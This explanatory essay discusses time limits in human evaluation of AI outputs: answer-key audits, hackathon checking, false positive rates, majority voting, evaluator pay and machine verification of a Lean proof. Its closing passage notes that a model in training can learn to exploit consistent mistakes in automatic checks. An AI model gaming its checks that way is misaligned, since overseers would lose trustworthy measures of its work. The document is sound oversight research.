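### Five minutes to approve an exam answer

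The expert reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam had at most five minutes for each rationale. Two later audits estimated that the official answers were wrong for around 30% and 18% of the questions they checked.

This case concerns gold labels. It isn't direct evidence of how well anyone checks AI outputs, because people wrote the answers. An evaluator who judged every answer correctly would still disagree with the answer key wherever the key is wrong, and anyone relying on the key would count those disagreements as the evaluator's mistakes.

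The 18% to 30% figures for five-minute reviews are the shares of *accepted* answers that were wrong, like the 22% for Ada. They are not false positive rates. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that reviewers accepted, so calculating it requires knowing how many wrong answers they rejected. If 250 of 1,000 submitted answers are wrong and reviewers accept everything, 25% of the accepted answers will be wrong and the review will have prevented no mistakes. If 400 are wrong and reviewers catch half of them while accepting all the correct ones, 200 of the 800 accepted answers will be wrong. That is also 25%, but the review will have prevented 200 mistakes.

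The way organisers collect hard questions can also raise the share of wrong answers before review begins. Suppose 5 of every 100 proposed questions have a wrong official answer, and the organisers keep only questions that AI models fail. A model that gives the true answer to one of those 5 is marked wrong, so all 5 stay in. If the models get 80% of the other 95 right, only 19 of those remain, and 5 of the 24 questions left for reviewers, or 21%, have wrong answers. As models improve, this filter removes more of the sound questions, so the share of wrong answers grows.

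We also don't know how much a longer time limit would have helped. A ten-minute literature search might have revealed some contradictions. Others might have needed a specialist who already knew the relevant paper, and a reviewer from a neighbouring field could have searched for an hour without finding it. Reviewing a sample of the same questions again with time limits of 5, 20 and 60 minutes would distinguish these possibilities, if the reviewers did not know which answers the audits had challenged.

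### Two days to build a program

Interviews can show what people do when a deadline leaves little time for checking. For *Quick Build, Careful Check?*, Zhou, Serebrenik and Nolte (2026) interviewed four participants in a hackathon, an event where teams build software in a short time. The four came from different teams, and each interview lasted about half an hour. The hackathon took place in central Europe in September 2025, and 90 people in ten teams had 28 hours to finish their projects. The judges gave credit for skilful use of AI.

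None of the four teams had rules about checking AI output, but all four participants said they wanted to check or change it before using it. One software engineer said people still had to go through generated code line by line. The engineer's team also compared one model's answers with another's. A robotics student said the team always edited what the AI produced, and described group pressure on members to understand their own code.

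A computer science student gave the clearest account of how a hackathon deadline changed checking. Normally, the student gave the AI small tasks in order to work through each result before adding it to the program. At the hackathon, the student had to let the AI write larger pieces at once. Afterwards, the student worried about being unable to explain every detail and wanted to rely on AI less in future.

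This change probably makes faults harder to find, even if a person spends the same time per line. Some faults depend on two lines together, and a 300-line program that arrives whole contains nearly 45,000 pairs of lines, compared with only 4,350 within ten separate 30-line pieces. The pieces can still conflict with one another, but someone who has understood the first nine has a good idea of what the tenth must fit, while someone who receives all 300 lines at once starts without that understanding.

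The deadline also affected how much code the teams had to check. The engineer who described checking line by line said the team could not have finished in two days without AI. People writing by hand would have produced less code and understood most of it because they wrote it. With AI, the teams had more code to check in the same 28 hours, and they also had to build, debug and present their projects.

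Another engineer was working in data science, an unfamiliar field, and often lacked the mathematics to tell whether the AI was doing the right thing. A later deadline might not have helped. In familiar fields, the engineer could see when a model was making things up. In the search model, the engineer's *u*, the share of faults a person would never recognise, was higher in data science.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that both time and knowledge limited the checking. This is plausible, but the evidence about time is thin because only one of the four described giving up small, reviewable steps. The participants were volunteers recruited through the organisers. People who check carefully may have been keener to talk about it, and few people like to tell an interviewer that they pasted in code without checking it. Zhou and colleagues did not measure how long anyone spent checking or how many faults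 remained in the finished projects. They plan a follow-up study that adds observation and records of people's exchanges with AI.

### What people report about their own checking

Researchers who use AI in their own work face a slower version of the hackathon problem. In *Managing Verification Debt*, Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) use *verification debt* to mean the checks people still have not done on AI-generated material after they have started to build on it. An unchecked idea does no harm while everyone treats it as provisional. The debt begins when someone designs an experiment around it or uses it to support another claim, and each further step makes a mistake harder to undo.

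A month after releasing a result on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated mathematical manuscripts, while mathematicians were still working through the earlier result. The manuscripts had reached different stages of checking, and some later needed revision or withdrawal. Even when a proof checker has confirmed a result, people have to work out what it contributes.

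Celik and Al-Hashimi also warn against estimating checking time from an answer's length. A short answer may contain one assumption that takes days to investigate, while an expert may need only minutes to check a long summary of a familiar subject. They wrote a commentary and did not measure checking time. However, their point fits the results of Villa and Halvey, whose participants made the most mistakes on documents that took them no longer than the others.

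People may also check less because they feel no need to. Celik and Al-Hashimi cite a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which those with more confidence in AI reported putting less effort into critical thinking. If confidence is the cause, a longer time limit would do little, because these workers would stop checking at the same point. But the survey can't establish that, since some of the confident workers may have been using AI for simple tasks where it rarely fails, in which case checking less was sensible.

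People also find it difficult to report their own effort accurately. In the experiment where people wrote essays with a chatbot's help, the groups rated their own critical thinking about equally, although the quality of their essays differed. People who skim a program and find nothing wrong may remember having checked it. If they miss a fault and blame the deadline, they may be right, but they may also have lacked the knowledge to recognise it, which is harder to notice and less comfortable to admit.

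The main limitation of interviews is that evaluators can't report mistakes they haven't noticed, such as accepting a wrong program they believe is correct. Companies could learn more by linking their records of reviewing time to faults found later in the same code, although they would still have to allow for some changes being harder than others.

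## How to choose a time limit

A company that records how long its reviewers take can let them set their own pace. Researchers running experiments and developers buying thousands of judgements from contractors have to choose a limit. Some well-known limits are based mainly on precedent, which gives them little support.

### Where the published limits came from

Wen and colleagues say that both their limits, three minutes for an answer and ten for a program, follow the practice of earlier papers. For the three-minute limit, they cite the second debate study by Parrish and colleagues, which allowed five minutes per judgement, and *Chatbot Arena* by Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024). Visitors to the Chatbot Arena website can keep chatting until they prefer one of the models. To check the visitors' votes, graduate students compared some of the same replies and looked up facts with a search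 engine, which took three to five minutes per comparison on average. Three minutes is the bottom of that range, and many comparisons must have taken longer than the average.

For the ten-minute limit, Wen and colleagues cite *Revisit of automatic debugging via human focus-tracking analysis* (2016), which used 207 participants and 17 tasks to test whether a tool that ranks suspicious lines of code helps people debug. Xia, Bao and colleagues, in *"Automated Debugging Considered Harmful" Considered Harmful*, object that the bugs were artificial, the programs were toys of 17 to 500 lines, and the participants were all third-year students. In their own study, 36 professionals worked on real bugs in projects of 22,000 to 96,000 lines. Without a ranking tool, they took 26 minutes on average to find and fix a bug.

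The programs in the ten-minute experiment were short, so they were more like the toy programs than the large projects. But debugging differs from judging because a person who is debugging knows there is a fault and can stop after finding it. An evaluator with a correct program has no fault to find, and so no such stopping point.

A pilot is a better basis for a time limit because it uses the same kind of people and material as the main study. Parrish and colleagues based their five-minute limit on how long pilot evaluators took. *Swarm Debugging* (2019) based its one-hour limit on mock trials, and *Debugging Static Analysis* (2018) used pilot participants to check that people could finish the tasks in 20 minutes.

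However, pilot times show when people stop, which may be long before or after the point where more time no longer helps. In the study of small online jobs, workers with no limit took twice as long as they needed to find a spelling mistake. Instructions can also act as a limit. *Swarm Debugging* gave participants an hour per fault but told them to expect about 20 minutes, which some may have taken as a hint to finish.

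### Whose judgement the limit should imitate

The right limit depends on the setting the experiment is meant to represent. Wen and colleagues note that much of the feedback used to train and rank models comes from anonymous people who spend perhaps a minute on each judgement, so three minutes is generous for that setting. The OpenAI contractors who reviewed code for planted bugs took about 50 minutes per review, so a ten-minute limit would understate how well reviewers like them perform. A researcher who wants to know whether people could catch an error at all should allow as much time as the budget permits.

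A time limit also affects which outputs researchers can use. *Debugging Static Analysis* had to simplify its programs to fit the 20-minute limit, and notes that real users would have more time and much more complicated programs. Xia and colleagues left out bugs that were too hard to fix in the session. These choices are reasonable, but they remove the cases where extra time might have mattered most.

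A realistic time limit also has to account for fatigue. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) had people look for unstated premises and conclusions in tweets, in sets of about 40. One person's mistakes came in streaks, mostly towards the end of a set, and the researchers suspect flagging attention or overload. This is weak evidence because it comes from one person, but checking 40 programs at ten minutes each would take nearly seven hours, and few people would check the last as carefully as the first. Short sessions reduce the problem, and randomizing the order of the outputs stops fatigue from affecting one model's results more than another's.

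### When one model writes more than another

The same time limit can affect the evaluations of two equally good models very differently. Suppose both models solve 70% of problems, but one writes programs of about 50 lines and the other writes programs of about 150. In ten minutes, evaluators can always finish checking the short programs but can finish only half of the long ones. When they finish, they accept 95% of correct programs and 20% of wrong ones.

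| | Short programs | Long programs |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that are correct | 70% | 70% |
| Programs accepted, if evaluators reject whatever they could not finish checking | 72.5% | 36% |
| Programs accepted, if evaluators accept whatever they could not finish checking | 72.5% | 86% |

In the middle row, evaluators reject just over half of the correct long programs. In the bottom row, the more verbose model appears better than the other, although it is correct no more often. Short but tangled code would have the same effect if it took as long to check.

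The right time limit for comparing two models depends on the purpose of the comparison. If people will have to check outputs in a hurry in practice, a model whose correct outputs they cannot follow in time is less useful to them, and both models should get the same limit. If the aim is to find out which model is correct more often, the limit should be long enough for evaluators to finish checking either model's outputs. A limit proportional to output length is a compromise, but it gives a model more of the evaluators' time if it pads its answers.

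Limits distort measurements of speed as well. In *Does Task Complexity Moderate the Benefits of Liveness?* (2024), programmers had up to 60 minutes to repair each defect. A repair that would have taken 90 minutes can count for no more than 60, so the cap made repairs in the hardest conditions look faster than they were. In *Show Me Why It's Correct* (2025), people had 20 minutes to choose a correct patch for a bug, and the researchers scored running out of time as a failure, the same as a wrong choice. That stops slow work from looking fast, but it groups people who were misled with people who needed a little more time. Recording timeouts as a separate outcome avoids both problems.

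### Limits that hide a difference

If a limit is so short that everyone guesses, or so long that everyone finds the fault, two models will look equally easy to check even when they are not. For example, the exponential search formula, applied to the ten-minute experiment, gave fault-finding rates of 0.135 per minute for programs written before RLHF and 0.079 for those written after, a difference that either kind of limit would hide.

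| Time spent per program | Faults missed, before RLHF | Faults missed, after RLHF | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 87% | 92% | 5 |
| 3 minutes | 67% | 79% | 12 |
| 10 minutes | 26% | 45% | 19 |
| 30 minutes | 2% | 9% | 8 |
| 60 minutes | under 0.1% | 1% | 1 |

The difference is largest at about ten minutes, which is between the average times needed to find a fault in the two sets of programs (7 and 13 minutes). So the rise in false positives that Wen and colleagues measured may be close to the largest that any time limit would have produced. The rise would probably be smaller if people had one minute or an hour.

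The lower rows assume that evaluators can recognise every fault, which is doubtful. If some of the later programs had faults that evaluators would never recognise, the difference would shrink less, or even grow, as the limit got longer. A researcher who can test only one limit and wants to detect a difference should choose one near the middle of the curve, where evaluators miss perhaps a third to a half of the faults, though it may not be the most realistic limit.

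### The cost of twenty minutes

Eighty hours of work buy 480 judgements at ten minutes each, or 240 at twenty. If the error rate is 30%, its standard error, which measures the typical size of chance variation, is

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 480) = 2.1 percentage points

at ten minutes, and 3.0 points at twenty. Doubling the time is worth this loss of precision only if it removes enough bias, meaning the gap between the error rate under the limit and the error rate the researcher wants to know.

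We can combine the bias and the standard error into a typical total error by adding their squares and taking the square root. Suppose reviewers in the setting of interest take twenty minutes and misjudge 25% of programs, while the ten-minute evaluators misjudge 30%. The ten-minute experiment then has a bias of 5 points and a typical total error of 5.4 points. The twenty-minute experiment has no bias and a typical total error of 2.8 points, so it is much better even with half as many judgements. If the bias were only 1 point, the ten-minute experiment would be better, with a typical total error of 2.3 points compared with 2.9.

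The break-even bias is about 2.1 points, which equals the standard error at the shorter limit because halving the number of judgements doubles the square of the standard error. With 800 hours instead of 80, the break-even bias drops to about 0.7 points. More hours reduce chance variation but not bias, so a study with many hours available should lean towards the more realistic limit.

These standard errors understate the uncertainty in most real experiments, for two reasons. First, the false positive rate depends only on the wrong outputs. If half the outputs are wrong and evaluators accept 30% of those, its standard errors are 3.0 and 4.2 points. Second, 480 judgements by ten people are not independent, because some people are more careful than others. Even a correlation of 0.05 between two judgements by the same person raises the standard error at ten minutes from 2.1 to 3.8 points. Hiring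 twenty people for half as many hours each would lower it to 3.1 points, at little extra cost beyond training them.

### Three evaluators and a vote

Another way to spend the hours is to have three people judge each output and take the majority verdict. If each accepts a wrong output with probability *p*, independently of the others, the majority accepts it with probability

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³.

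If three evaluators judge independently and each has a 30% chance of accepting a wrong output, the majority will accept it 22% of the time, a modest gain for three times the work. If each has a 65% chance, the majority will accept it 72% of the time, so voting makes the error more likely when most evaluators tend to accept the wrong output. In the ten-minute study's question task, individual evaluators accepted wrong answers about 65% of the time after one of the training runs. Majority votes on those answers could well have been less reliable than single verdicts.

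A stricter rule is to reject an output if any of the three rejects it.

| Wrong outputs accepted | One evaluator | Majority of three | All three must accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, errors independent | 30% | 22% | 3% |
| 65%, errors independent | 65% | 72% | 27% |
| 30%, of which 20 points are faults that everyone misses | 30% | 23% | 20% |
| 30%, all of them faults that everyone misses | 30% | 30% | 30% |

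The strict rule works very well when evaluators' errors are independent, but in the third row it still accepts 20% of the wrong outputs, because adding evaluators doesn't help when they all miss the same errors. Smith and colleagues found that programmers who missed a bug had often looked at the faulty line, so an extra evaluator may also see the fault without recognising it. The strict rule also rejects more correct outputs. If each of three evaluators wrongly rejects 10% of them, the strict rule rejects 27%, compared with 3% under the majority rule.

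Three people working for ten minutes each use as much evaluator time as one person working for thirty. Three people are better if evaluators miss different faults because they think of different tests, but one person is better if checking requires long, connected work that each of the three would have to start again. Combining the three verdicts by vote can produce better verdicts for training a model, but a study of how often hurried people are wrong should report the individual verdicts, even if it also combines them.

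### Pay, checks and "unsure"

A time limit has no effect on people who stop long before they reach it, and the way people are paid often gives them a reason to stop early. Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues warn in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* that pay per task encourages efficiency at the risk of rushed work. A flat rate per task also pays less per hour on long outputs, so people have an incentive to rush the ones that need more time. Hourly pay removes that incentive, though companies that supply hourly workers may bring it back by setting quotas.

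Bonuses for correct verdicts have to be large to persuade evaluators to spend more time. Suppose another ten minutes would raise an evaluator's chance of a correct verdict from 70% to 80%, and the evaluator values those minutes at $3. The extra work raises the chance of winning the bonus by only ten percentage points, so it is worthwhile to the evaluator only if the bonus is at least $30 per program. For judgements that take many minutes, it is cheaper to pay by the hour and ensure careful work in other ways.

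The most promising of these is to mix in outputs whose gold label the researcher already knows. Hettiachchi and colleagues asked online workers to draw a box around every face in a photograph, and accuracy fell as the number of faces rose. They tried paying per face, giving bonuses afterwards, splitting up the task, having workers improve one another's boxes, and telling workers how they had done on known-answer photographs. Only this feedback improved quality. The best version adjusted the testing as people worked and attached consequences to the results, raising accuracy by about 7% over the baseline. A missed face is obvious once pointed out, so feedback may help less with subtle faults in code.

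Feedback on known-answer programs also teaches evaluators what to look for. If those programs all fail on empty input, evaluators will learn to test empty input and may neglect everything else. Developers who want the best possible verdicts should accept that risk and vary the programs. To measure ordinary evaluators, researchers should give feedback only during practice, then use known-answer programs without feedback to find people who aren't trying.

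Hettiachchi and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that the number of known-answer items should be the square root of the number of judgements, so ten for someone who judges 100 outputs. Ten is too few to rank people by skill, because someone who misjudges 20% of outputs could easily get none or four of them wrong. But it is enough to detect someone who accepts everything, because an honest evaluator who accepts 30% of wrong programs would accept five in a row only about once in 400 tries. The wrong programs should have obvious faults. Otherwise, researchers will dismiss people for missing faults that are hard to spot, and the remaining evaluators will be better than those the study was meant to represent.

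A few careless evaluators can distort a ranking when the differences between models are small. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) found that models could shift by as many as five places in a public ranking if 10% of the votes came from people who were indifferent or trying to cheat.

Some evaluators will try hard and still not know, and an "unsure" option lets them say so. The pay should make honesty worthwhile. An evaluator who wants to earn the most should give a verdict only when the chance of being right is above

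(pay for "unsure" − pay for a wrong verdict) / (pay for a right verdict − pay for a wrong verdict).

If a right verdict pays 60 cents, a wrong one nothing and "unsure" 45 cents, evaluators earn more on average by giving a verdict only when their chance of being right is above 75%. This payment may not be enough to get unsure evaluators to abstain, since some evaluators in the second debate study thought their job was to pick an answer. Parrish and colleagues had to promise that nobody would lose the work for abstaining often.

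Researchers should report "unsure" as its own category rather than count it as a rejection. Button labels should also make clear what judgement each button records. Chatbot Arena offers "tie" and "both are bad" to visitors who can't choose, but neither fits someone who has not had time to judge the answers.

Evaluators also need notice before their time ends. In *Using Hypotheses as a Debugging Aid* (2020), participants had seven, ten and twenty minutes for successive stages of a debugging task, and the software moved them on automatically when each stage's time ran out. If software does this to an evaluator in the middle of a test, the researcher may lose a verdict that the evaluator could have given with five more seconds. A countdown that stays in view, like the one Parrish and colleagues kept visible as people scrolled, prevents this. But in the alien-medicine experiment, people who had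 worked with a countdown kept hurrying after it was gone. Judgements of ten minutes or more would probably be better served by a single warning with a minute left, followed by a short period in which evaluators can enter a verdict but no longer see the output.

### A procedure

None of this yields a number that suits every study, but it does suggest a way to find one.

1. **Decide what the limit stands for.** Write down whose judgement the experiment should imitate, and whether the time includes reading the problem and explaining the verdict.
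2. **Run an untimed pilot.** Pay by the hour, and include correct and wrong outputs from every model. For each model, find the time within which evaluators finish 90% of their judgements. If a planned limit is longer than that time for one model and shorter for another, it will treat the two differently.
3. **Use at least two limits.** Give most evaluators the main limit and a random group a limit about three times as long. Each person should work under only one, because habits of hurrying carry over.
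4. **Check whether the main limit is binding.** Count the judgements that end in its last tenth, and ask people how rushed they felt, as the survey in *Show Me Why It's Correct* does. The count alone can mislead, since people who know they have ten minutes may plan a ten-minute check and finish in eight.
5. **Report both error types and the time spent.** Give false positives and false negatives with the number of outputs behind each, the median and spread of the times, the share of timeouts and of "unsure" verdicts, and how evaluators were paid.

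Comparing time limits takes the most evaluator time. Evaluators need up to 67 hours to judge 100 wrong programs with a ten-minute limit and another 100 with a thirty-minute limit, and up to 67 more hours for the same number of correct programs. If the false positive rate falls from 30% to 15%, the standard error of that difference is about 6 percentage points, so the comparison can detect a large effect of time but not a small one.

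The next step depends on the result of the experiment with the longer limit. If people with the longer limit make far fewer errors, the main results apply only to hurried evaluators, and the researcher should say so. If they use the extra time and still accept as many wrong programs, they probably need better tools or more knowledge. If they barely use it, the reason may be their pay or how soon they feel sure, and the experiment has not shown how spending more time would affect their errors.

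### When a machine should do the checking

For some outputs, no practical time limit is long enough. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's AI (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. People needed 5.5 seconds to find a spelling mistake in a sentence. At 5.5 seconds a line, one reader would need about 26,000 hours, or 13 years of full-time work, to read the proof, and an evaluator with ten minutes would get through about 110 lines. Even then, they could notice misprints but not follow the argument.

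Nobody needs to read the proof that way to know it is correct. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the day after its release, following several independent checks. Michael Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that computer checks also confirmed a 76,000-line version that appeared five days after the original. Even that version would take a person about three weeks to read at the same speed.

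People only have to confirm that the formal statement means what Riemann conjectured, which requires checking a short statement and the definitions it relies on. Twelve specialists could each spend a whole day on this, about 100 hours in total, so there is no reason to hurry them.

Most cases are less extreme, and the choice depends on how often someone will use the check. In the bookshop problem, a programmer might need an hour to write a slow program that tries every set of books and compare its answers with another program's on thousands of small random shops. If there is only one program to check, a person can do it faster, in ten minutes. But a model can easily produce 200 attempts at the same problem during training. Human checking of those would take 33 hours, and each verdict would be less reliable than the comparison.

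A machine check should replace the human verdict when it tests the property that matters and lets through fewer wrong outputs than people would. Often it meets only part of that standard. In METR's study, maintainers rejected about half of the AI-written patches that had passed automated tests, in some cases because the patches broke other code. The machine can then run the tests while people spend their time checking what the tests don't cover.

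Automatic checks also make the same mistake every time, so a model in training can learn to exploit that mistake. Evaluators should therefore spend some of the hours these checks save reading a random sample of the accepted outputs, with no time limit.
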